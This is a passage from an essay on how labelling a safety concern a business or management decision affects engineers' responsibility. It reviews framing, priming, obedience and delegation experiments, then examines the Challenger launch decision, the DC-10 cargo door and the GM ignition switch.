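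| Ethical commercial | $5.76 | $17.95 |
| General commercial | $19.25 | $28.30 |
| No commercial | $16.09 | $27.37 |

People in the business group lied more than people in the ethical group, as the researchers had predicted, but about as much as people who had watched nothing. The ethical commercial reduced lying, and the business commercial had no detectable effect. A summary that compares only the business and ethical groups makes it look as if business thinking led otherwise honest people to lie.

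The researchers suggest that a business frame may be many people's default. That would explain the numbers, but so would a business commercial that had no effect. Either way, the word "business" may change little for an engineer who had no particular view of a release. The engineer in the invented case did have a view, and the first study can't show whether someone who already sees the ethical side stops acting on it when a manager changes the subject.

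The experiment has other limits. The gap between the business and ethical groups was about 0.4 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the frames made no difference. The ethical commercial also encouraged viewers to think about how they could help others, so it did more than relabel a decision. Afterwards, 95% of the business group and 91% of the ethical group reported the expected mindset. Some of them may have guessed what the researchers were looking for, and because the money was imaginary, they lost nothing by being honest.

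The second study used 202 students and replaced the commercials with pictures of a stack of money, the tablets of the Ten Commandments, or a fish. This time the difference in lying between the business and ethical groups was marginal and not statistically significant by the usual threshold. Students who saw the money reported thinking more about costs and benefits and less about the other player. Their lying again did not differ detectably from that of the neutral group, which had seen the fish.

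Three further studies tried to change people's behaviour within a frame. The first, with 137 participants, is the closest of these experiments to the manager's reply. Participants wrote about what goes into a business or an ethical decision, then completed words such as "profit" or "virtue". Some then had to write a short analysis of the costs and benefits to themselves. This increased lying in the ethical frame but had no detectable effect in the business frame. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the increase, but its test statistic implies about 0.009.

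So a person can start out seeing a decision as ethical and still behave worse after an instruction to weigh costs and benefits. But the instruction told participants to consider only their own gains and losses. A product manager may also count what customers gain from an earlier release, and an engineer might reasonably consider those gains too.

In the next study, 151 people thought either about themselves or about both players before dividing the money. Those in the business frame lied less if they had thought about both players. This somewhat supports a checklist item about who could be harmed, at least for engineers who have stopped thinking about that. In the last study, 210 people described either next Monday or a Monday two years away. Writing about the distant Monday reduced lying in the business frame, supposedly because it encourages people to think about broad purposes instead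 of details.

The five studies gave mostly consistent results, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. In the four that reached significance, the p-values for the main prediction ranged from about 0.01 to just under 0.05. A real effect tested on large enough samples should produce more values well below 0.01. The paper's notes also mention earlier studies that the researchers left out. These had failed to support another hypothesis, that people in a business frame focus more on themselves, and the researchers ran new studies to address the earlier studies' limitations. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but the published studies are only a selection of those they ran.

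### Money cues and moral reminders

The second study's pictures of money and the Ten Commandments came from earlier research on priming, in which researchers expose people to a cue and test whether it affects what they do next. Both cues once seemed to have strong effects on honesty.

*Seeing green* (Kouchaki, Smith-Crowe and colleagues, 2013) reported four studies of money cues. People exposed to the idea of money expressed more unethical intentions than a control group and were more likely to adopt a business frame. In the last two studies, money triggered the business frame, which led to unethical intentions and behaviour. If these findings were reliable, merely mentioning revenue in a release meeting could make the people in it less careful.

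Other researchers have struggled to reproduce money priming. Doug Rohrer and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which money cues made people more supportive of free markets, and found no significant effect in any attempt. Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories repeated the same experiments, mostly failed to reproduce it too. These replications measured political attitudes, not honesty, so they don't directly contradict Kouchaki and colleagues.

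But Vadillo, Hardwicke and Shanks (2016), in *Selection Bias, Vote Counting, and Money-Priming Effects*, found that many published results in the wider literature were only just statistically significant. In the early experiments they examined, 86% of the results were significant, although the studies had on average only about a 68% chance of detecting effects of the size they reported. The simplest explanation is that researchers left unsuccessful results unpublished or analysed their data until they found a significant result.

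Lodder, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive meta-analysis of money priming*, pooled 246 experiments, including unpublished ones. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, but they found signs that publication bias had inflated it. The largest effects came from laboratory studies in which people handled actual money and researchers measured their behavior. Some version of the effect may therefore be real, but Lodder and colleagues wanted larger, preregistered studies to check.

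The Ten Commandments reminder has fared worse. In the original experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), 229 people solved number puzzles, and some of them could exaggerate their scores for a chance at more money. The reminder seemed to have eliminated cheating, as those who first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77 correct puzzles on average, while those who recalled books from high school claimed 4.22.

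Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated this in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants. The original researchers approved the procedure, and everyone agreed on the analysis in advance. In the main analysis, people who could cheat claimed 0.11 more puzzles after the moral reminder than after the neutral one, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer puzzles to 0.31 more, which excludes the original reduction of 1.45.

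Other priming experiments have also failed to replicate. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of priming experiments. Of the 18 that involved at least one of the original researchers, 12 succeeded. Independent teams ran the other 52. None of those succeeded, and their average effect was practically zero.

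Kouchaki and colleagues' results therefore shouldn't carry much weight until an independent team reproduces them. The same goes for the second study in *It's Just Business*, whose pictures came from this research. The first study may have the same problem, because its most interesting result, that an ethical cue reduced lying, is the kind of effect that 25 laboratories looked for and didn't find.

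However, when the manager in the invented case says "The release date is a business call," someone with power over the engineer's work is explicitly telling the engineer who will decide. That is different from showing the engineer a picture of money. The failed replications leave open whether such a statement works, but they make it less plausible that it works merely because people associate the word "business" with money.

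### Engineers who are also managers

Many engineers become managers while still working as engineers, and the two jobs can conflict. In *Different hats, different obligations*, Leavitt, Reynolds and colleagues (2012) studied people with two occupational identities in one field study and two experiments. They argued that each identity includes ideas about what a person owes to others, and that the situation makes one identity or the other more prominent.

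Some engineer-managers were asked to recall a time when they had acted as managers, and others a time when they had acted as engineers. All then judged whether it might be acceptable to give an illegal gift for the sake of business. More than 50% of those who recalled acting as managers said it might be, compared with 13% of those who recalled acting as engineers. A gap that wide would be unlikely to arise by chance even with only 30 people in each group.

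This result is more relevant than the dictator games because the participants actually held both roles. The experiment also resembles the instruction to put on a "management hat" before the Challenger launch, though an order from a senior executive is much harder to ignore than a writing exercise. But we can't tell from the comparison which role moved people from their usual opinion. Perhaps thinking as a manager made them more tolerant, or thinking as an engineer made them stricter, as the ethical commercial may have done.

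Judging a bribe is also different from judging a technical risk. An engineer may simply apply a learned rule against bribery, and a manager may have more experience of countries where business gifts are normal. Neither fact predicts how they would respond to an agent that deletes backups. The experiment also relies on a cue to activate an identity, so it should be independently replicated before anyone treats the size of the gap as settled, even though recalling one's own work is a richer cue than looking at a picture.

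### Following orders

The best-known experiments on giving up responsibility to an authority are Stanley Milgram's. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter told 40 men to give another man a stronger electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the victim was an accomplice. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In one session that Milgram transcribed, a worried participant asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said yes, and the participant continued.

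That exchange closely fits Bandura's account of displacement, but Milgram's data on responsibility fit it less well. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram reported how participants divided responsibility for the shocks among the experimenter, the victim and themselves. Men who had defied the experimenter took about 48% of the responsibility themselves, while men who had obeyed took about 36%. But both groups assigned the experimenter nearly the same share, just under 40%. The obedient men put the difference on the victim, assigning him about twice as much responsibility as the defiant men did.

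Participants gave these answers afterwards, so the answers may be excuses rather than the reasons they acted. Still, they suggest that people can shed responsibility in ways other than saying "they told me to." An engineer in a lab might instead blame customers for not keeping better backups.

In *Meta-Milgram*, Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry (2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% continued to the maximum shock, well below the famous 65%. Obedience depended on the experimenter's legitimacy and directness, on how close the participant was to the victim, and on whether others resisted. When two apparent fellow participants refused to go on, only 4 of 40 people continued to the end. One colleague who objects openly may therefore help a hesitant engineer more than a training course would.

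Another difficulty is that some participants didn't believe the shocks were real. Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain stopped at a lower average voltage than those who had doubts. Disbelief probably inflated the obedience rates. Something similar may happen in software, where 3 failures in 200 test runs can seem not quite real until someone loses their files.

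Jerry Burger's partial replication, *Replicating Milgram* (2009), stopped at 150 volts to protect participants. At that point 70% were prepared to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. *In Their Own Words* (Burger, Girgis and Manning, 2011) examined what these participants said during the experiment. Most expressed concern for the victim whether or not they continued. Those who refused were more likely to say they felt personally responsible.

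This is some of the most useful evidence for distinguishing fading from displacement. People who continued had generally noticed that someone might be suffering, so they hadn't lost sight of the moral side of the situation. The refusers differed in feeling responsible for the outcome. The comments were spontaneous and the researchers didn't assign anyone to feel responsible, so the feeling may have caused the refusals or merely accompanied them.

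The same analysis found that the experimenter's prompts worked less well the more they resembled orders. Participants tended to resist when told that they had no choice. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have argued from results like this that Milgram's participants cooperated willingly because they believed in the scientific project. If so, an engineer may be more likely to hand off responsibility to a manager who calls the release important for the company's mission than to one who gives an order.

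Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016), in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, avoided two weaknesses of Milgram's method. Their participants earned money by actually harming each other, with small fines or painful shocks. The researchers also measured the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling an outcome through one's own actions, without asking about it directly. They measured how much time participants perceived between an action and its result, because people perceive less time when they act voluntarily.

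In some rounds participants chose freely whether to harm their partner, and in others the experimenter told them what to do. They judged the interval between pressing a key and hearing the resulting tone to be longer when they followed orders than when they freely chose the same harm. Their brain activity also showed a weaker response to the outcome under orders. This suggests that people who say they were only following orders are not always making it up afterwards.

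But a slight change in perceived time is very different from a belief about responsibility. A person can feel little control over an act and still think it was wrong. The orders were also far more specific than anything in the invented case. The product manager decided when the model would ship, but nobody ordered the engineer to leave the failure rate out of the risk register.

### Passing the choice to someone else

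People can avoid an uncomfortable decision by delegating it. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had some participants divide money between themselves and a recipient, while others hired agents to do it for them. Over repeated rounds, recipients received significantly less when agents divided the money, and in many cases close to nothing.

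The participants who hired agents never had to choose a selfish split themselves. They could keep agents who shared little and drop the more generous ones, and the agents wanted to be hired. The same thing could happen in a company without anyone intending it. If product managers prefer testers who don't hold up releases, they never have to ask for lenient tests. Testers who want to stay on good projects will learn that leniency is expected, and each side can then regard the other as responsible.

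Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012) studied whether other people accept this division of blame. In groups of four, one participant could split money equally, give most of it to themselves and a second participant, or let the second participant choose between those splits. The other two could then pay to reduce somebody's earnings. When the second participant chose the unfair split, they directed most of their punishment at that person and largely spared the one who had delegated the choice. Participants also delegated much more often when punishment was possible.

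So delegation can protect the person who delegates, and people know it. An engineer who expects an investigation may have a selfish reason to make sure the decision belongs to the product manager, whether or not the engineer feels responsible. The punishment shows whom the losers blamed, but not what the delegators felt or whether the losers were right. By Thompson's criteria, someone who gives a choice to a person with an obvious interest in the unfair option may still have helped cause the outcome.

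The participants in these experiments had the right to decide and gave it away, while the engineer in the invented case probably never had the right to choose the release date. The results apply more directly to a lab where a safety team could have stopped the release but chose to refer the decision to the business side. They also apply to the engineer's decision about what to write down, which was always the engineer's to make.

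### Deciding in a group

Diffusion of responsibility is hard to study outside the laboratory because large groups differ from small ones in many ways. Armin Falk and Nora Szech isolated one of these differences, the chance that one person's choice affects the outcome. In their experiments, they offered participants money to agree to the killing of a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals that would have died without the experiment, so a participant who refused the money saved a mouse's life.

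In *Morals and Markets* (2013), about 46% of people who decided alone took 10 euros and let a mouse die. Falk and Szech later worked with Thomas Neuber on *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), which put people into groups of eight. All eight mice died if even one member agreed to it. Significantly more people agreed to the killing than when each decided alone about one mouse, and a similar experiment about charity gave the same result. People's beliefs about their own influence largely explained the difference.

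Those beliefs could be accurate. If each of the other seven members has a 46% chance of choosing to kill, the chance that all seven refuse is 0.54 to the seventh power, or about 1.3%. So a person who refuses gives up the money and almost certainly saves nothing. People may correctly calculate that their refusal won't matter, which is different from a vague sense of sharing the blame.

This excuse comes from the rule for combining the choices. If a release needed all eight signatures, one person's refusal would be enough to stop it. But eight vetoes would block many safe releases by mistake, as in the earlier example of 40 engineers. A lab could keep more of the benefit by giving each person sole control over a defined claim, such as the estimated failure rate, instead of a veto over the entire release.

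Someone who can't change the outcome may still have a reason to refuse. An engineer's objection can inform the next release even if this one ships, whereas a refusal in the mouse experiment left no useful record. So the experiment probably exaggerates how pointless it is to object in a company that keeps and reads its files.

### The untested case

None of these experiments studied a working engineer who raised a safety concern and then heard a leader call it a business matter. The participants generally began with no concern of their own, and their prospects didn't depend on whoever gave the instruction. We therefore don't know how much an engineer would change after hearing "that's a business call." Engineers might resist more than online volunteers because of their professional training, or give way sooner because they fear for their jobs.

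Even so, "call" probably matters more than "business" in the manager's sentence. The experiments on orders, delegation and group decisions all change who decides or whether one person's choice counts, and they show effects on behaviour, blame or the sense of agency. Their methods are very different, so they are unlikely to all share the same flaw. The experiments on business frames depend more on a few modest results and on the kind of cue whose effects often fail to replicate. A manager who avoided the word "business" but otherwise handled the decision the same way might therefore change very little.

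That could be tested with working engineers. Each would review the 3 failures in 200 runs and recommend a delay, and a manager would reject the recommendation. The manager might call the date "a business call" in one version and "my call" in another. In a third, the manager might repeat the 1.5% failure rate and promise to take responsibility for it. In a comparison version, the manager would give no reason. All the engineers would later see a new build fail in 30 of 200 runs.

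The researchers would record whether each engineer reported the new result before asking who was responsible for it, because the question could remind engineers to report it. If 60% reported it after one wording and 40% after another, a study would need about 95 engineers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The first two versions differ only in whether the manager calls the choice a business decision or the manager's own decision, so comparing them would help separate the effect of the label from the effect of taking the decision away from the engineer.

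## The Challenger launch decision

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built its booster motors, had recommended against launching in the cold, and their managers had overruled them. Within a month, several of the people involved testified under oath to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission. Their testimony partly makes up for what the experiments lack, because it comes from working engineers who had raised a concern and then heard a senior manager take the decision away from them.

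### The evening of 27 January

Each booster was a stack of segments. At every joint, a primary rubber O-ring, backed by a secondary one, had to seal in hot gas within a fraction of a second of ignition. Rubber stiffens in the cold, so the engineers feared that the primary ring would seal too late, when the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to work.

Allan McDonald, who directed the motor project, was in Florida for the launch. That afternoon a colleague at the plant in Utah told him that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight. McDonald asked the plant to recommend a minimum launch temperature and said that this should be an engineering decision, not a program management decision. He raised the question of who should decide hours before any manager ruled on it.

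According to the Commission's chronology, the main telephone conference began at about 8:45 p.m. It connected Utah, the Kennedy Space Center in Florida and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for the next morning was 29°F (−2°C). Joe Kilminster, the vice president for booster programs, said he couldn't recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

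NASA's managers challenged the data. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, argued that nobody had shown a link between cold and leaks, since gas had passed a primary O-ring on the 53°F flight and on one at 75°F (24°C). He also objected to setting a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and later accepted that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over its objection.

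Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's leading O-ring specialists, answered that the colder flight had leaked much worse. It had left jet-black soot around as much as 110 degrees of a joint, compared with greyish patches over about 40 degrees on the warmer flight. When NASA asked him to quantify the effect of cold, he could say only that cold was "away from goodness".

Kilminster then asked for five minutes off the line, but the caucus in Utah lasted about half an hour. According to Boisjoly, Jerry Mason, the senior manager there, opened it by saying they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the motor cases, walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint on a pad. Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the soot. Each man stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them.

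Mason repeated that this was a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. He then polled three other managers, Lund, Kilminster and space division head Calvin Wiggins, but not the engineers. All three agreed with him that it was safe to launch. They reasoned that O-rings had sealed in tests with about three times the worst erosion on the earlier cold flight, and that the secondary ring was already in position if the primary one failed.

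When the conference resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy wanted the recommendation in writing. McDonald, as the senior Thiokol man in Florida, expected to have to sign it and refused, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it.

| Step | On 27 January |
|---|---|
| The engineers raise a concern | Thiokol recommends waiting for 53°F |
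| A leader classes the question as commercial | Mason calls it a management decision, but doesn't mention cost or schedule |
| The decision right moves, or its holder becomes plain | Four managers decide without the engineers |
| The engineers stop owning the outcome | Two stop arguing but still oppose the launch, while McDonald keeps arguing |
| Nobody records the objection or takes it higher | The fax omits the engineers' opposition, and NASA's top shuttle managers don't hear of it |

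The second and fourth steps fit the launch decision least well. Mason testified that the caucus discussed only flight safety, so he changed who would judge the danger without openly changing the subject to money. The invented product manager did the reverse, answering a question about backups with a statement about a date. The fourth step concerns what the engineers felt after the managers voted, which is harder to establish than what they did.

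### How the participants explained their own parts

Mason explained that the engineers couldn't calculate how quickly a cold O-ring would move, so somebody had to use judgement. On 14 February he had told the Commission that in such a case a rational decision becomes "the responsibility of management". This doesn't follow. The test in Harris, Pritchard and Rabins's textbook leaves questions that need technical expertise to engineers, and a shortage of data makes their expertise more necessary. When Rogers asked whether the hat remark had pressured a subordinate to change his mind, Mason said he hoped not, but that people could interpret it that way.

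Rogers also asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he changed his hat. Lund did not mention the hat in his reply. He said that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its motors were ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, and they couldn't. He said he had not noticed the reversal until days later. This mechanism differs from relabelling, because someone who must prove danger will lose most arguments about an untested condition, whatever anyone calls the decision.

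Boisjoly came closest of the witnesses to saying that the decision was no longer his. He told the Commission that he respected management's right to take an engineer's input and decide, so there was no point in doing more. He left the room feeling defeated, but also that he had done all he could to stop the launch. Thompson said that perhaps he had not communicated well. Neither man had come to believe that the launch was safe, so they resemble engineers who dissented and were overruled more than engineers who gave up responsibility for the outcome. But they voiced their dissent inside the company, with the telephone line muted. Boisjoly wrote his down that night in his own notes, where no one at NASA could read it.

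Brian Russell, an engineer in the booster program office, described a more mixed state of mind. He said almost nothing in the caucus because Boisjoly and Thompson were already making the case as well as he could have. He remembered wondering whether he would have the courage to say no if Mason polled him. Mason didn't, and Russell concluded that the decision belonged to the vice presidents and that there was nothing more to say. He thought the risk had increased but did not see it as dangerous. He said he slept well, though his wife disagreed. His account includes fear, deference and handing off responsibility, which suggests that these categories can overlap in one person.

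McDonald is often treated as the hero of this story, and he did take the greatest personal risk. But even his refusal to sign the launch recommendation rested partly on the view that the decision belonged to someone else. He corrected press reports that his supervisor had overruled him, saying he had chosen not to sign because the engineers who had the data should make the recommendation. He couldn't hear the caucus and thought the engineers might have reconsidered.

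Unlike the others, McDonald went on objecting after the decision. He told Mulloy and Reinartz that he wouldn't want to explain this launch to a board of inquiry. He said he would cancel it for any of three reasons: the O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and a storm that had driven off the booster recovery ships. They replied that these were not his problems but that they would pass on his concerns, which McDonald presumed meant all three. Mulloy told Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about the ships but not about the argument with Thiokol, which he considered a matter for his own level and already resolved.

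### How far to trust the testimony

The witnesses testified after the accident had killed seven people, and each had a reputation to protect. NASA had not recorded the conference. Thiokol based its chronology on conversations among the participants, which Mason said had produced a consensus on the order of events. Boisjoly's notes are better evidence than most of the testimony because he wrote them on the night of the conference and the morning of the launch, except for a short entry after the accident. McDonald wrote his notes after the accident.

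On 25 February McDonald, Boisjoly, Lund and Russell all said that the burden of proof had reversed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be, because the witnesses had heard one another. The astronaut Robert Crippen had made the same observation eleven days earlier, at a session where McDonald, Boisjoly and Lund testified, and McDonald credited him with it. But Russell remembered making the point to his wife when he got home from the meeting, before the accident. Kilminster, who signed the fax, denied feeling any such burden.

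The most important contradiction concerns how many engineers opposed the launch. On 14 February Mason estimated that five or six were against it, and Lund guessed that about as many thought it was acceptable. Boisjoly later testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching before or during the caucus. Both accounts could be accurate if the managers counted quiet engineers as supporters. Mason said he knew his people well enough to judge their feelings. He described Russell as neutral if anything, but Russell was wondering whether he dared to say no. After the meeting, Lund did ask one quiet specialist, Jack Kapp, who said he would have made the same decision.

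Statements about what people would have done deserve the least trust. William Lucas, Marshall's director, told the Commission that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed. He may have been right, but by then he could hardly have said anything else. No one took sworn testimony about launches that went well after an argument, so we can't tell from this record how often managers overruled engineers without harm. Thompson couldn't immediately recall an earlier case of managers overruling engineers at Thiokol.

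### The Rogers Commission's finding

The Commission concluded that the decision to launch was flawed, and that NASA would probably not have launched that day if its decision-makers had known all the facts. Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, did not know that Thiokol had objected. Neither did Aldrich or the launch director.

Only one of the Commission's four findings concerns the caucus. The Commission found that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The other findings concern how NASA handled information. The readiness reviews had not conveyed the growing doubts about the joint, and Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. After an O-ring problem in 1985, Mulloy had imposed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for six flights in a row, but the senior managers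 didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

The decision would be commercial if Thiokol's managers made it to please NASA, their customer, but the evidence for that is indirect. Mason denied that cost had any bearing, and Kilminster said he felt no significant pressure to change his mind. But the managers found only one piece of evidence they had not already discussed with NASA, the margin for erosion, and Kilminster conceded that Thiokol had possessed it all along. They also reversed themselves within an hour of hearing that NASA was appalled. A wish to please NASA is a plausible explanation, but so is Lund's, and both could be true.

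### Accepting the risk one flight at a time

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of NASA's records on the joint from its design onwards, disputes the account common in engineering textbooks, in which managers overrode engineers. On repeated flights, engineers and managers found damage that the design was not supposed to allow. Each time, they analysed it, found a reason to think the joint would still seal, and declared the risk acceptable, and they came to expect the damage. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance, an idea that investigators also applied to the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. In her account, nobody needed to break NASA's rules to launch Challenger, because the rules required quantitative evidence and Thiokol's engineers had a strong suspicion and inconsistent data.

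*Power to Explore* (1999), Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring's history of Marshall, also emphasises the years of technical judgement that led up to that evening. Lynch and Kline based their advice to look for trouble in routine work partly on Vaughan's account.

Much of the testimony supports this reading. The astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, asked Mason whether Thiokol had been willing to accept damage to a part whose failure would destroy the shuttle, and he replied that the answer had to be yes. The worst erosion on the cold flight of January 1985 had been 38 thousandths of an inch, and O-rings had sealed in tests with about 125 thousandths missing, so the managers spoke of a safety factor of three. Boisjoly testified that an O-ring in one of these joints had eroded more on the second shuttle flight, so the margin over the worst known damage was less than a factor of three.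 The physicist Richard Feynman, another member, asked why erosion a third of the way to failure on one flight made it unlikely that erosion on the next would be three times as deep. Aldrich testified that the booster project had not classed erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system that tracked anomalies from flight to flight.

The engineers had also helped justify continued flights. Boisjoly inspected the joints after the cold flight of January 1985, and he doubted that, without his first-hand report, Thiokol could have persuaded NASA to keep flying. On the night before the Challenger launch, he presented a chart taken word for word from a briefing the previous August. The chart had helped explain then why flights could continue, so NASA's managers had some reason to ask what had changed.

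But some engineers had not grown used to the damage. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in a memo that a similar failure in another joint could cause "loss of human life", and asked for a full-time team to work on the problem. In August Thompson recommended that the shuttle stop flying until Thiokol could double the squeeze on the O-rings, but he never received a formal reply. Boisjoly and Thompson, who argued longest in the caucus, had been objecting for months, so Vaughan's theory describes the organisations better than it describes these two men.

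The last evening still mattered, despite the long history. Hardy had said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. If the four managers had kept the original recommendation, Challenger would almost certainly not have launched that morning. It might then have flown on a warmer day with the same joint, at a temperature no one had shown to be safe, since the flight at 53°F had also leaked.

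### What the management label changed

If Vaughan is right, calling the question a management decision does little to explain why Thiokol accepted the risk. The engineers' case had already struggled to meet NASA's technical standards before Mason told Lund to put on his management hat, and the managers could defend the launch with arguments engineers had supplied.

The order of events also counts against the idea that the label silenced the engineers. By Boisjoly's account, Mason first spoke of a management decision at the start of the caucus, and Boisjoly and Thompson kept arguing until it was clear that nobody was listening. Mason made the hat remark afterwards, to Lund. It may have changed Lund's vote, as the experiment by Leavitt and colleagues on people who are both engineers and managers would suggest, but Lund gave a different reason and nobody can now check whether it did. Nothing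 in the testimony indicates ethical fading among the engineers, since Boisjoly, Thompson and McDonald saw the danger throughout.

Mason's ruling changed who had a vote, and therefore what NASA heard. It let four managers report a single recommendation, when Thiokol would otherwise have had to report a divided opinion. By five the next morning, Reinartz was telling Lucas that Thiokol and Marshall agreed. The engineers in Utah could have spoken when Reinartz asked for objections, since the microphones in their conference room picked up anyone who talked. But their own vice presidents had already decided, and speaking up would have meant contradicting them in front of the customer. This fits the experiments on delegation and authority better than those on business frames.

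The ruling also removed the minimum temperature that McDonald had asked for and the engineers had given NASA. The managers approved one launch under one forecast and set no temperature below which their approval would lapse. Lund later agreed that Thiokol would certainly have refused to launch at 9 or 10°F. On the morning of the launch, a NASA team checking for ice pointed an infrared thermometer at the right-hand booster and read about 8°F near its lower end. This was the temperature of a metal surface, not of the air or an O-ring, and the reading may have been inaccurate. The team didn't report it to anyone who could have asked Thiokol what it meant, because no launch rule limited the booster's surface temperature.

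## The DC-10, General Motors and Boeing 737 MAX cases

Investigators of the DC-10 airliner, the General Motors ignition switch and the Boeing 737 MAX had to reconstruct decisions that took years, mostly from memos and emails, whereas the Rogers Commission could question nearly everyone who took part in one evening's argument over launching Challenger. In these three cases, a single sentence that turned a safety question into a commercial one is harder to find, and sometimes an engineer wrote it.

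### The DC-10 cargo door

Most airliner doors are slightly larger than the hole they fill, so cabin pressure holds them shut. The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, and only their latches held them against the pressure. According to MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* (2026), the door had three safeguards against bad latching: lock pins, a vent that kept the hold from pressurising, and a warning light in the cockpit. All three depended on one linkage, which a baggage handler could bend by forcing the handle.

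Losing the door could destroy the aircraft because the cabin floor above the hold had too few pressure vents. If the hold suddenly lost pressure, the cabin air would push the floor down, severing the control cables that ran through its beams. The floor had collapsed this way in a ground test in 1970. On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 carrying 67 people lost its rear cargo door near Windsor, Ontario. The floor partly gave way, but the crew kept enough control to land.

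Dan Applegate was director of product engineering at Convair, the General Dynamics division that built the DC-10's fuselage and doors for McDonnell Douglas. Fifteen days after the Windsor accident, he wrote to his supervisor, J. B. Hurt, predicting that cargo doors would come open at some point in the aircraft's twenty or more years of service and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), he wanted Convair to raise the matter urgently with McDonnell Douglas and called its repairs "Bandaid fixes". He added that even a perfect door would leave the floor vulnerable to a bomb or a mid-air collision.

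Applegate began this memo with "the potential for long term Convair liability", so he framed the problem commercially before Hurt did, though people often describe the memo as a safety warning that managers turned into a question of money. He may have thought liability was the argument most likely to move his superiors. Hurt replied that he did not dispute the facts or the concern. He called the matter an "interesting legal and moral problem" and warned that if Convair raised it with McDonnell Douglas, Convair might have to pay for much or all of the redesign.

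Hurt's answer is hard to explain as ethical fading, because he used the word "moral". He saw the moral question but let a contract dispute decide what Convair would do. Design News reports that Convair's senior managers then concluded that they had no responsibility to warn McDonnell Douglas, which they assumed already knew about the problem. McDonnell Douglas did know that the doors could fail, but Convair, which built the fuselage, had not shared its prediction that aircraft would be lost.

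McDonnell Douglas had meanwhile avoided an order to make the repairs. Staff at the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had drafted an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey by law. McDonnell Douglas proposed sending the airlines service bulletins instead, which are only recommendations. The head of the FAA accepted this in what Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* called "a gentleman's agreement", and the FAA's regional office stopped pursuing the directive.

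On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its rear cargo door about ten minutes after leaving Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people on board. One of McDonnell Douglas's service bulletins had called for a support plate that would have stopped a handler from forcing the door's handle. The company's records showed that it had fitted the plate to this aircraft, but investigators found that the plate had not been installed.

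According to Design News, any of the directives the FAA issued after the crash would probably have saved the passengers if it had come earlier. The FAA is less certain about the door, since the false record might have hidden the missing plate even if the repair had been mandatory. A better-vented floor would have protected the aircraft whether or not anyone had fitted the plate, so this was probably the more valuable part of Applegate's advice. In 1975 the FAA ordered airlines to modify the floors of every wide-body aircraft then in service.

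Applegate seems not to have raised his warning outside Convair. The memo became public only through the lawsuits that followed the crash, and he avoided commenting on it. He had recorded his dissent, and his superiors had overruled him. The memo doesn't show whether he still felt responsible for the doors afterwards.

### The General Motors ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small General Motors (GM) cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes. The airbags also lost power, so they might not inflate in a crash.

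GM took more than a decade to recall these cars, and in 2014 it hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why. His team conducted more than 350 interviews and reviewed 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. GM paid for the inquiry, which is a reason to be cautious about findings that favour the company.

Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch, approved it in 2002 although it took less force to turn than GM's specification required. He called it "the switch from hell" because its other faults gave him so much trouble (MPR News, *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes*, 2014). Drivers soon reported that their cars had stalled. GM's staff classed these stalls as a "customer convenience" problem because they believed that a driver could still steer and brake (Valukas, *Report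 to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, 2014).

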